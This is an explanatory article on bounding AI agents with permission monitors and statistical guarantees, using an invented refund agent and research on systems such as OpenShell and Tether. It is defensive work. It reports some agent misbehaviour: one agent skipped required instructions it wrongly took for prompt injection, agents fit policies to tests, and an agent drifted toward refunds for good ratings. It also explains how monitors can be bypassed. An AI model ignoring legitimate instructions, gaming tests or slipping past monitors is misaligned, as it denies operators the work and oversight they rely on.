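# Permission Checks and Probabilistic Guarantees for Keeping Learning Systems Within Bounds

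## What it means to keep a learning system within bounds

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, chatbots and the programs that cars use to recognise pedestrians. Some learning systems stay fixed after release, while others keep changing in use. Keeping such a system within bounds means stating a limit on its behaviour and producing evidence that the limit holds.

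A bound can apply to single actions, such as never paying out more than a given sum, or to how often something happens, such as making wrong payments in no more than a given number of cases per thousand. For the first kind, a permission check determines before each action whether a written policy allows it. For the second, a probabilistic guarantee gives an upper limit on the share of runs in which violations occur, along with the confidence in that limit and the conditions under which it holds.

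### An agent that issues refunds

For example, an online shop might use an AI agent to handle customer support. The agent may issue refunds of up to $200 on verified orders, but it must never send customer data outside the company. It should grant wrongful refunds, meaning those the customer isn't entitled to under the shop's policy, in at most 0.5% of cases. The agent also learns as it works, by keeping notes on past cases and rewriting its own instructions based on experience.

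The shop is invented, but developers already test agents on similar work. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes six tasks from an e-commerce company's support desk. In one, the agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but the customer demands far more than the limit, and a larger refund needs an approval that does not exist. In another, someone has planted a comment in the ticket, written as if by the customer, saying that support staff had approved refunding the whole amount.

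The core of such an agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot issue a refund by itself. It needs a harness, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and code around the model that turn it into an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the harness as determining what the model receives as input, which tools it may call, where the agent's state is kept and when a task stops. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that looks up an order or sends an email. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in a fixed format, for instance the word "refund" with an order number and an amount. The harness parses the request, executes it, and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.

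An agent works in a loop. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise of the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes, tests agents that reason about the next step, call a tool, observe the result and repeat until they finish the task or hit a limit. In one of the 12 tasks, the agent handles a refund. It has to authenticate the customer, check the company's policy, the order history and the billing data, and follow a different procedure because the customer's record carries an internal risk flag, all without revealing the flag.

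A run is one complete sequence of actions on one task. For the refund agent, a run starts with the customer's first message and ends when the case closes. A run should not be judged by its final state alone, because that state can be correct even if the agent broke a rule along the way. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries, gives the example of a return that the agent processed without the customer's explicit confirmation, although the records look correct afterwards. Baek and colleagues had the same problem with leaked credentials, so they had their automated judge inspect what the agent passed to the email tool, since the agent's closing message might not mention the leak.

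Every action in the loop exists as text before it takes effect, so the system can include a monitor, a component outside the learned part that receives every proposed action first and can block it. *CXBench* has a similar but simpler mechanism. In its default mode, the agent only prepares a draft, and the surrounding software submits it once the customer has confirmed the required fields.

### Why reading the code does not settle the matter

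In an ordinary refund program, the $200 cap is a line of code. An auditor can find the line, follow every route that leads to a payment, and confirm that none bypasses it. Aviation safety engineering relies on this kind of tracing, from the requirements on the aircraft down to each item inside it. The tracing fails with a learned component. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that the designer never writes the lowest level of requirements, because training produces it in the form of weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). Each weight is used in simple arithmetic, but none corresponds to a requirement that anyone could identify.

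For small networks, a proof can sometimes replace the reading. But Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, observe that traditional verification already struggled with programs of several thousand lines, while modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. Methods for proving properties of a network work only when the network is small or few of its inputs may vary. The paper adds that engineers of critical software can at least aim for a program with no faults, whereas failures in learned models are "too easy to find" for anyone to hope for that.

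A language-model agent can handle the same complaint from the same customer differently on two runs, because the model computes probabilities for what text comes next and the software usually draws from them at random. The model also receives instructions and data through the same channel, as text, so the shop's policy, the customer's email and a planted comment in a ticket are all just words in its input. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, count this mixing among the reasons permissions are harder to manage for agents than for earlier software.

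A limit that exists only in the prompt is more like a request than a limit. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a transcript in which a support agent with authority to refund $500 correctly escalated a refund of $899. In the same run, the agent skipped the retention script that its role instructions required, on the grounds that the wording resembled prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to redirect a model). An auditor could not have predicted from the code which of these instructions the agent would follow.

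An auditor can still read the refund tool, the database lookup and most of the harness, because they are ordinary code. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends using such code to check the real state deterministically and run the sensitive steps "rather than trust the model's word".

### The two verdicts and who asks for them

The claim "this action is allowed" concerns one proposed action at one moment. Checking it requires a written policy and a component that applies the policy, but no explanation of why the model proposed the action. If the agent requests a $350 refund that the policy forbids, the monitor blocks it, whether the request came from a misread invoice or a customer's clever phrasing.

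Security auditors ask for this verdict because they must assume that an adversary picks the cases. A low violation rate among ordinary customers offers little protection once one customer finds a message that causes a violation and sends it a hundred times. The auditors apply principles from older software. Under least privilege, a component gets only the access its task requires. A check that fails closed blocks the action whenever it cannot reach a decision. Michael and Roesner single out customer-service agents as a case where such limits matter, because these agents serve many people with different goals and no single user's wishes should determine what that user may do through the agent.

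A permission check can allow an action that is wrong. For example, a $150 refund on a verified order passes the check even if the customer's story is false. The check's reliability also depends on what makes the decision. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but some permission systems use a second language model to decide, which makes the check itself a learned component with its own error rate.

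A probabilistic verdict gives a limit on the violation rate, a confidence level, and the conditions under which the verdict applies. The violation rate is the probability that a run breaks the bound under a named distribution of tasks. For the refund agent, the verdict might state that wrongful refunds occur in at most 0.5% of runs, with 95% confidence, provided that incoming cases resemble last quarter's and the agent has not changed since the test. Safety engineers have used such numbers for decades. Bensalem and colleagues define a learned classifier's error as the total probability, under the expected pattern of use, of all the inputs it gets wrong. They note that this equals the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who have that figure for each part can calculate the risk for the whole installation.

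Baek and colleagues' results show why the words "named distribution" matter. In the Singapore institute's test environment, one of their three models met every safety criterion in all 60 of its runs on six tasks designed by Singapore. In the same environment, the same model met every criterion in only 33 of 55 completed runs on the six Korean tasks, which leaned more towards software operations and publishing. Each figure describes the model's safety only on that set of tasks.

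The confidence level accounts for luck in testing. An agent with a 1 in 200 chance of breaking a bound in each run will still get through 60 independent test runs without a violation about 74% of the time, so 60 clean runs are weak evidence for a limit of 0.5%. The confidence level is how often the procedure that produced the limit gives a correct one over repeated samples.

Regulators tend to ask for the second kind of evidence and to want the conditions spelled out. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that it looks for evidence of safe and reliable performance within a "declared operational domain". It also suggested that authorities ask how an operator detects degraded performance or drifting data after deployment. EASA scales its demands to the risk. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently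 verifies its outputs, but it does if people rely on those outputs unchecked. This connects the two kinds of evidence, at least by analogy, because less has to be established about the learned part when a check outside it catches more.

### Which limit suits which verdict

The refund agent's limits divide according to what a checker can know at the moment of action.

| Limit | What decides it | Verdict that suits it |
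|---|---|---|
| Refund at most $200 | The amount in the proposed refund | Permission check |
| Refund only verified orders | The order's status in the shop's records | Permission check |
| Never send customer data outside the company | The recipient and the content of a message | Permission check, though the content is hard to judge |
| Wrongful refunds in at most 0.5% of cases | Whether the customer was entitled to the money | Probabilistic guarantee |

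A program can look up the amount and the order status, but it usually cannot look up whether the customer is entitled to a refund. That may depend on whether a kettle arrived broken or broke later, and the shop may learn the answer weeks afterwards or never. If a rule could identify wrongful refunds in advance, the shop would block them all and would not need a 0.5% allowance.

The data limit falls between the two. The word "never" calls for a permission check, which works well for the recipient's address. But personal details can also appear reworded in the middle of a paragraph. Baek and colleagues used a language model as judge partly because fixed text patterns miss such rewordings, but such a judge makes mistakes at some rate. The rule's wording is also a problem. Every reply to a customer leaves the company, and most replies contain that customer's data, so the agent can't do its job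 without breaking the rule as written.

### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

A frozen system is a learning system that does not change while it is in use. The FAA calls this "learned" AI, and its developer can put each new version through safety assurance before release. The FAA uses "learning" AI for systems that change in operation. Nobody can qualify every version of such a system, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this kind of assurance as a research topic.

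The refund agent is a system that changes, and any lasting change to it is an update. If an agent adapts its tone to an angry customer but the effect ends with the run, it has not been updated. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) similarly require a persistent effect on how the agent acts, but they count only changes that the agent makes from its own experience. A verifier has reason to count an engineer's manual edits too, since after either kind of change the system is no longer the one that passed the test.

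Learning can lodge in three places.

- **Weights.** The shop, or the vendor of the model, retrains the model on last month's tickets, and the numbers inside the network change.
- **Memory.** The agent stores a note that a customer with a broken kettle was happy after an immediate refund. The weights stay the same, but the harness retrieves the note for the next kettle case, and the model starts from different text. In the test protocol of Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, every response goes into the memory pool in this way after each round.
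- **Instructions and tools.** The agent rewrites a line of its standing prompt, reorders its steps, or writes itself a new script for looking up orders.

Researchers classify the changeable parts of a learning system differently. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, list model, memory, tools and workflow. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) keeps the model frozen and lets an automated editor revise four parts: the system prompt, hooks that add guidance at certain points in a task, a store of lessons, and the tools. Prompts, workflow and tools can be grouped together because all are editable text and code outside the weights.

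A system can change even when its model is frozen. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a paper on coding agents, harness code changes much faster than developers retrain models, and a harness update can fundamentally alter what an agent does. A vendor's promise to pin the model version covers only the weights, so the harness can still change.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk class, but it has a similar feedback loop in which refunds earn good ratings, good ratings become notes, and the notes encourage more refunds. Shao and colleagues observed a simulated service agent learning to associate refunds with good ratings. The $200 cap can still hold if the agent cannot rewrite the monitor that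 enforces it. The 0.5% figure may no longer hold, because it was measured before the notes changed the agent.

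## Writing a bound that can be checked

The shop's limits are still too vague to check. "Wrongful refunds in at most 0.5% of cases" doesn't specify who decides that a refund was wrongful, how long they have to find out, or whether a case with two bad refunds counts once or twice. Two careful auditors could study the same agent and reach opposite verdicts. The wording has to define what counts as a violation and what evidence would reveal one.

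### A limit on actions is a set of allowed runs

The writer of a limit on actions first decides how to record a run. *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning and enforcing agents' tool use, records it as a list of tool calls, each with its arguments and result. A rule is then a logical formula, and the allowed runs are the lists that make it true. In the paper's example, the agent must look up a reservation before cancelling it.

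Two of the refund agent's limits fit into one such formula: for every refund of amount *v* on order *x*, *v* is at most $200, and an earlier lookup of *x* returned "verified". Writing the formula out reveals gaps that were hard to see in the English version. For example, the agent could refund the same order $200 five times, because the formula limits each refund separately. If the shop meant $200 per order, the formula has to limit the total refunded on each order.

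A bound can also fail to cover what an agent should do when a lookup fails. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for writing behaviour contracts for business agents, separates four outcomes of a lookup: a value, an empty match, an error and a stale record. An agent that lacks a required fact must hold off or pass the case to a person, and it must never turn an error into a default such as zero or "no".

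The formula also covers only what its writer named. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, even those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Similarly, the shop can also lose money through store credit, a discount code or a free replacement.

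### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's main result concerns monitors that can only watch a run and halt it before a bad step. Such a monitor works under three restrictions:

- It sees one run, so its decision cannot depend on what the system does in other runs.
- It sees only the past. If the run so far is unacceptable, it must halt now, even though later steps might have put things right, because those steps may never come.
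- It must act at some definite step, so every forbidden run has to reveal its fault after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Formally, a set *P* of allowed runs is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to any run in *P*. Schneider proved that a watch-and-halt monitor can enforce only safety properties.

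The $200 cap qualifies because a $350 refund remains a violation whatever happens afterward. The rule "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" does not qualify. The refund could still arrive no matter how long the customer has waited, so the run never reaches a point where it has definitely failed.

A requirement with a deadline, such as "within five days", is a safety property, because a violation is plain once the deadline passes. But a monitor cannot enforce the deadline by halting the agent, because the clock keeps running. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds a general theory on this difference between actions a monitor can prevent and actions it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login, but it cannot enforce delivery within three time units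 of a request, because the step that breaks the rule is a tick of the clock. The writer of a bound can therefore test it by asking whether, at the moment the bound breaks, there is an action the monitor could have refused.

The shop's rule about customer data fails for a different reason. To tell whether a message reveals a secret, a monitor would need to know what the message would have been in other runs, where the secret was different. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent such leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that implies the absence of leaks. The shop can do the same by letting the agent, within a case, open only that customer's records and write only to that customer's address. A program can check this without judging any text, and the agent can still answer its mail. The agent's notes on past cases have to count as records too, or they will carry one customer's details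 into another's conversation.

A stricter rule also forbids some harmless runs, and prohibitions alone can't limit how many, because an agent that does nothing violates no safety property. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of run-time safety for tool-using agents, Ray (2026) tested 23 language-model judges on 132 short instructions, with each judge's blocking threshold set to miss at most 5% of the violations. At that threshold, every judge blocked everything. The shop therefore also needs a limit on how many deserved refunds the agent or its monitor may refuse.

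A monitor that can edit a run can enforce more rules than one that can only halt it. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analysed monitors that suppress actions and insert them later. Suppose every refund needs a matching ledger entry, and the agent makes the entry after the refund. Between the two steps the run breaks the rule, but the next step can repair it, so the rule is not a safety property. An editing monitor holds the refund back, returns a provisional "done" to the agent, and releases both actions once the entry arrives. They prove that this technique can enforce any decidable rule that allows an infinite run exactly when the run so far complies at infinitely many points, provided that the rule also allows doing nothing. Every safety property fits that description, and so do many rules about transactions.

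The technique works only when actions can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample, since a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. Ray proves the matching limit for a gate that must immediately allow or block each irreversible action. Such a gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot retract the payment, and blocking it would disrupt runs in which the confirmation was coming. An agent can leave a bank transfer in a queue for an hour, but it can't delay a question to the customer if it needs the answer to continue.

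### Why one bad run does not refute a rate

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, compare two promises about response times. The first, "The mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second," is a condition on single runs, so an auditor can test any run against it. The second, "The mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second," is a condition on the whole set of runs, which the paper calls a hyperproperty. An auditor cannot test a single run against it, because a very slow run may be acceptable if slow runs are rare. The paper also shows that no finite collection of observed runs can strictly refute the second promise, because the system might have other, faster runs that bring the overall mean down.

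A violation rate behaves the same way. One log entry with a $350 refund refutes "the agent never refunds more than $200". One wrongful refund does not refute "at most 0.5%", because an agent exactly at that limit produces an average of five in 1,000 cases. Even 20 in 1,000 would not logically contradict the bound, but an agent at the limit would produce 20 or more in fewer than one in a million such samples, so the shop would be right to reject the claim. Evidence for or against a rate is always probabilistic in this way.

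So no monitor can enforce the rate itself. A monitor could halt the agent after the fifth known wrongful refund in a month, but that would enforce a different bound, a cap on the count, and would cover only refunds already recognised as wrongful. Clarkson and Schneider make the same substitution when they note that capping the maximum response time in each run turns their example into a safety property.

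To support a rate, the verifier needs either a sample of runs or a model for computing the probability. The model would have to give the probability of every next step from every state, including what customers write. Nobody has such a model for a support desk, so in practice the evidence is a sample of runs and a statistical calculation of the limit it supports.

### Seven slots for a probabilistic bound

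Requirements engineers already write probabilistic requirements by filling in template sentences. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends the requirements tool FRET from 160 templates to 560 and translates the filled-in sentences into probabilistic logic. When the evidence comes from a sample, the sentence must also state what was sampled and which system produced it, and a template with seven slots covers this.

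| Slot | What it settles | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What counts as a violation, and who decides | A refund the customer was not entitled to under the shop's written policy, as judged by a trained reviewer 60 days after payment |
| Unit | What the rate counts | One closed support case, which is one run |
| Task distribution | Which cases the rate describes | Cases like those that reached the support desk in July to September 2026 |
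| Limit | The highest acceptable probability | 0.5% |
| Confidence level | How reliable the procedure behind the limit is | 95% |
| Conditions | What must hold for the claim to apply | The monitor is running, order records are current, and nobody is systematically probing the agent for weaknesses |
| System version | What exactly was tested | Named versions of the model, prompt, tools and monitor, and a dated copy of the agent's notes |

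The full bound is that, with 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of cases like those from July to September 2026 include a refund that a reviewer finds unjustified after 60 days, if the listed conditions hold and the agent is the version tested.

The event slot should name one kind of harm. Song describes a release that would pass on its average score because it raises overall accuracy from 86% to 91%, even though it adds a 4% regression on a compliance rule. The slot also needs a rule for cases the reviewer cannot decide. Song's contracts count an undecided verdict as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules they exclude it from the count and report it separately. The shop should count undecidable refunds as wrongful, or the agent's score will improve whenever its records get worse.

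The version slot has to cover more than the model. The changes that Song lists as altering an agent's behaviour include a retired model, a prompt edit, a revised policy and a changed data format upstream.

### How the unit changes the meaning

Suppose the desk closes 10,000 cases and pays 1,000 refunds, and 50 of those refunds are wrongful, each in a different case. Wrongful refunds then occur in 0.5% of cases and make up 5% of refunds. Both figures are accurate, and a vendor may prefer to quote the smaller one.

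The number of cases matters as well. If each case independently carries a 0.5% chance of a wrongful refund, the chance of at least one in 1,000 cases is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. A manager who hears "0.5%" and expects a month without wrongful refunds has mistaken a per-case rate for a monthly one. To keep the chance of any wrongful refund in 1,000 cases below 5%, the agent would need a per-case rate below about one in 19,500.

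By the same arithmetic, a 0.5% chance of violation per action becomes 5.8% over a run of 12 independent actions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) avoids confusing the per-action and per-run probabilities by defining reliability over a whole session, as the probability that every hard constraint holds at every step, given that the preconditions held at the start.

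These conversions assume that failures are independent, but one agent's failures are often related. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. The shop has one agent handling many cases rather than two agents working on one task, but the same concern applies, because an agent that misreads a policy clause will make the same wrongful refund to every customer the clause affects.

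Some conclusions hold without independence. The expected number of cases with a wrongful refund is still five in 1,000, and adding up the per-action chances still gives a ceiling of 6% for the 12-action run. But the 99.3% chance of at least one wrongful refund depends on independence. In the extreme case where either all 1,000 cases go wrong or none do, that chance is only 0.5%, but when it happens all 1,000 cases have a wrongful refund.

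### The limit and the confidence are different numbers

The 0.5% describes the agent, and the 95% describes how often the procedure behind the limit produces a correct limit. Multiplying the two numbers, or calling the agent "95% safe", confuses them. 95% confidence also does not mean a 95% probability that this particular agent is under the limit. Calculating that probability would require a judgment about the agent made before the test.

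The same data can support different pairs of limit and confidence level. For instance, 600 independent test cases without a violation support a limit of about 0.5% at 95% confidence, or about 0.77% at 99%, for the same agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues raised the certified minimum reliability of a chain of four agents from about 25% to 41% without improving the agents, by using more of the measured patterns of joint success and failure in the analysis.

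Some guarantees have no separate confidence level. One of Ray's certificates limits the chance of an unsafe run on average over both future runs and the random choice of calibration data (labelled cases set aside to choose a threshold). An unlucky choice can leave the shop with a threshold whose true rate of unsafe runs is above the limit. The confidence slot for such a guarantee should read "on average over calibration samples", because "95%" would mean that the limit holds for at least 95% of calibration samples.

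### Three harder wishes

"No unfair treatment" could mean that two customers with the same relevant facts should get the same decision. A violation involves at least two runs of the system. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2023) gives the security version as a formula over every pair of runs, which requires the visible outputs to agree throughout if the permitted inputs agree. A tester can submit the same complaint twice with only the customer's name changed and compare the results. Live monitoring is harder because the monitor must store past runs and compare each new one with them. It would also make the first decision binding on later customers with the same relevant facts, even if that decision was a mistake.

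The strict version fails for an agent that draws its text at random, because even the same complaint under the same name can get two different answers. Clarkson and Schneider describe a probabilistic form, in which each visible outcome must be equally likely from any two starting points that agree on the permitted facts. No sample can confirm exact equality, so the shop has to choose a tolerance, which makes this a bound with seven slots again. For example, refund rates for matched cases might have to differ by at most two percentage points between named groups. Somebody still has to decide which facts are permitted, such as whether a customer's past refunds may count against them, and that decision requires a judgment about fairness that can't be reduced to a formula.

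A total spending cap, such as "Pay out no more than $5,000 a day", is a safety property rather than a statistic if the recorded run is the whole day's sequence of payments across all cases. Ray treats a similar rule, a daily cap per recipient. The monitor keeps one counter for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if the new total stays within the cap. The shop needs a single counter, a clock the agent cannot alter, and a monitor that reserves the money before releasing a payment. Without that reservation, two payments processed at the same moment could both be checked against the old total and both go through. If the agent can hand work to other agents, they must draw on the same budget. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for resource limits on agents, includes conservation laws for this situation.

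**Harm that appears weeks later.** A customer claims that a parcel never came, the agent pays, and a month later the courier finds the signature. By Basin and colleagues' distinction, the discovery is something the monitor can only observe. The shop has three options, and can use more than one:

- It can require evidence that exists at the time, such as a courier report, and accept that some honest customers won't have it.
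- It can hold the payment until the facts are in, which keeps the action preventable but makes everyone wait.
- It can leave the harm to a rate, with the follow-up period written into the event, as in the 60 days above.

The third option has a drawback for an agent that learns, because the verdict on September's agent comes in late November, by which time the agent may have changed many times. It also depends on someone reviewing the refunds. If the shop reviews only those that draw attention, the rest will pass as rightful by default, so the reviewer needs a random sample of refunds.

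### Choosing the form

| The wish concerns | Form of the bound | What counts against it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action, judged on facts available at the time | Permission check | One action | Refund at most $200 |
| The order or total of actions | Permission check with stored history | One finite stretch of a run, or of a day's runs | Lookup before refund; $5,000 a day |
| Steps that belong together, where the action can wait | Monitor that holds actions back | A release without the matching step | Refund and ledger entry |
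| Something that must happen in time | Deadline with an alarm | The deadline passing, which a monitor can detect but not prevent | Reply within five days |
| A judgement no program can make at the time | Rate with seven slots | A sample with too many violations | Wrongful refunds in at most 0.5% of cases |
| Equal treatment | Paired test, or a limit on the difference between two rates | One pair if the agent is deterministic, otherwise a sample of matched cases | Same complaint, different name |
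| Harm that appears later | Rate with a follow-up period, plus a check on early evidence | A random sample reviewed after the period ends | False claims of non-delivery |

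## Checking and enforcing permissions

A written limit has no effect until a program checks the agent's proposed actions against it. That program can fail because the policy is wrong, the agent reaches a tool by a route the program does not monitor, or the program incorrectly predicts what an action will change.

1. List every action the agent can take and what each one changes. The list includes store credit and discount codes as well as refunds. An email discloses whatever it contains, and a saved note changes what the agent reads in later cases.
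2. Write the policy in terms of those effects, and grant only what the task needs.
3. Analyse the policy with a solver, a program that searches for requests on which the policy gives the wrong answer.
4. Put a monitor on every route by which the agent can cause an effect.
5. Test the monitor at the edges ($200.00 and $200.01), with two requests at the same moment, and with a database that returns errors. Run a large set of ordinary cases too, and count how many the monitor wrongly blocks.
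6. Log every proposal with the decision, the policy version and the facts the monitor used, in a place where the agent cannot write. Log the refusals as well, because a customer who wrongly gets no refund may never complain.

Tool design is a good place to apply least privilege. If the refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and always refunds the card used for the order, the agent can't send money to a stranger's account, so the policy needs no rule about accounts.

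NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a way to keep later grants small too in OpenShell, the company's system for running agents in sandboxes (isolated environments with limited access to files and networks). An agent that needs more access drafts a rule, such as permission to write to one documentation folder, and a person approves or rejects it. If the person rejects the rule, the agent receives the reason and can use it to draft a narrower one. This works only if the person reads the proposals, and Michael and Roesner note that users who face too many permission prompts often grant too much.

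Security engineers call the fourth step complete mediation, meaning that no action takes effect unless the monitor has checked it. A shop can lose this protection by leaving the payment system's password where the agent can read it. An agent able to run scripts could then pay customers directly, bypassing the monitor on the refund tool. In OpenShell, a supervisor program outside the agent's environment checks outgoing requests. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor also holds the real credentials and inserts them only after a request passes the checks. A request that got around the supervisor would therefore reach the payment system without a valid password.

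### One refund and one email

The monitor intercepts each proposed action, predicts the state it would lead to, checks that state against the policy, and then commits or blocks the action. To do this, it needs its own record, which at the shop holds the total refunded on each order, the total paid today, the customer whose case is open, and the customers whose data the model has read during the run.

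Suppose a customer has already received $120 for a kettle's broken lid and now complains about the heating plate. The agent looks up the order, finds that it is verified, and requests another refund of $90. The harness sends the request to the monitor before any money moves. The monitor adds the $90 to a copy of its record, which brings the order's total to $210 and the day's total to $3,470. The day's total is under the $5,000 cap, but the order's total is over the $200 cap, so the monitor blocks the refund. It discards the copy, leaving the order's recorded total at $120, and sends the agent the reason.

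The agent can now pass the case to a person or request $80. If it requests $80, the monitor reserves the money, records the new total of $200, and releases the payment. If the payment service then fails to respond, the monitor has to keep the reservation until it is confirmed whether the money went out. Otherwise a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

The customer has asked for confirmation of the refund at a new email address, so the agent next writes an email to that address. The monitor intercepts the email and works out who would receive whose data. The model has read only this customer's records, but the new address is not on the customer's account, so the monitor blocks the email. The agent tries again with the address on file, and the monitor releases the email.

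If the agent had earlier retrieved a note that named another customer, the monitor would block the email and every other email for the rest of the run, including those to the correct address. The monitor cannot determine which words of an email came from the note, so it has to treat every word as if it might have. The shop can prevent these blocks by removing names from notes before the agent saves them.

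### Asking a solver about the policy

Tests of a policy cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduces a verification tool for the policy language CEL, also warns that AI agents may write policies fitted to the existing tests, which may then fail on other inputs in production.

A solver looks for a failure among all the inputs it can describe. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds of up to $200 on verified orders, and a colleague later adds a rule that allows a refund of the full price for returned goods. The policy now allows a refund if

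(verified and amount ≤ 200) or (returned and amount ≤ price).

The shop still requires that no refund exceed $200. Someone therefore asks the solver whether the policy allows any request that the requirement forbids, meaning some *x* that satisfies allowed(*x*) and amount(*x*) > 200.

The solver treats the amount, the price and the two yes-or-no facts as unknowns and looks for values that make the whole condition true. It finds none under the rule for verified orders, because an amount cannot be both at most $200 and above $200. Under the rule for returned goods, it finds a counterexample, a $350 refund for a returned item priced at $350. The shop can read this as an ordinary case and see what went wrong. If the shop adds the $200 cap to the returns rule, every possibility ends in a contradiction, which proves that no request can meet the condition, whatever the amount or price.

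The shop should also ask the reverse question, whether the policy refuses any request that it ought to allow.

Limits on totals need one more step, because they must hold over a sequence of requests of any length. The usual method is induction. Each order starts with $0 refunded, which is within the $200 limit. The monitor allows a refund only if the new total is at most $200, and no other action changes the total. So if the total is within the limit before an action, it is also within the limit afterwards. Since every order starts within the limit, its total stays there however many actions the agent takes.

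### What NVIDIA's prover and Tether prove

NVIDIA applies this kind of analysis to permission changes in long-running agents, using the policy prover that Watson (2026) presents in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*. An operator sets the outer boundary, and the prover checks whether a policy stays inside it. For example, the boundary might let an agent read the issue pages of one code repository, while a proposed rule would let it read everything the organisation has published. The solver would then return a specific request that the rule allows and the boundary forbids, such as one for a different repository.

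Comparing two policies is reliable only if the policy language is simple enough for a solver to settle every case. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this as a reason for moving OpenShell to Cedar. Cedar is an open policy language in which the comparison is decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches an answer.

According to NVIDIA, OpenShell evaluates each action by the program that makes it, its destination, its method and its path. A proof over those fields covers every request they can describe. It does not cover the text inside a permitted message, what the receiving server does with a permitted request, or whether the enforcement code behaves like the model the solver analysed. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the general point that a checked proof "only verifies its own model and spec". They add that as proofs get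 easier to produce, choosing the right model and specification becomes the bottleneck.

A check on single requests also misses harm that builds up over several steps. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) count OpenShell among the systems that judge each request without regard to earlier ones, and Raman lists policies about time as future work. Tether, from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, keeps a history and monitors agents that type commands into a computer's shell, where the text of a command may not reveal its effects. For instance, a command that runs a Python script might open a network connection that doesn't appear in the command line.

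Tether checks what a command does by running it in isolation. File changes go to a disposable layer over the file system, and a proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. It translates these into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

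The history consists of labels on files and on the agent's working memory. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then issues the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload. The copy passes the "sensitive" label to the report, so Tether blocks the second upload. It would also block the upload if the agent had first copied the inventory through several temporary files.

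Sistla and colleagues tested a policy with 24 rules, too many for anyone to verify by reading. They therefore stated seven requirements that the policy must meet, including that data labelled secret never enters the agent's working memory and never leaves the local network. For each requirement, a language model tries to write either a proof by induction or a counterexample in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs mechanically. A mistaken proof does no harm, because Lean rejects it. All seven requirements now have proofs that cover runs of any length.

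The proofs concern abstract actions, so they hold for a real computer only if Tether correctly translates system calls into those actions. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation but did not prove it correct. They generated chains of file transfers with known correct answers, carried out each transfer by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's answers with the correct ones. The operating system, the tracing software, the proxy and Lean's compiler also have to work. Someone also has to label the files correctly, because the proofs do not protect a secret file labeled public.

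On recorded runs from two collections of coding and administration tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, blocked 91.6% of the same attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Auto Mode received Tether's policy as text, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but fewer attacks (89.2%).

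The comparison somewhat favours Tether. The figures cover only runs "within its scope", meaning that every action ran in the foreground and left a trace Tether could interpret. They exclude runs with database queries or background processes, which Tether can block outright but cannot yet follow data through. The team also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so the rate of false blocks on new tasks could well be higher than 4.7%. In 17 of the 74 false blocks, a command such as a search of the whole disk had opened a secret file, and Tether had to treat the agent as having read it, as the shop's monitor does with a note that names another customer.

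### What existing permission systems offer

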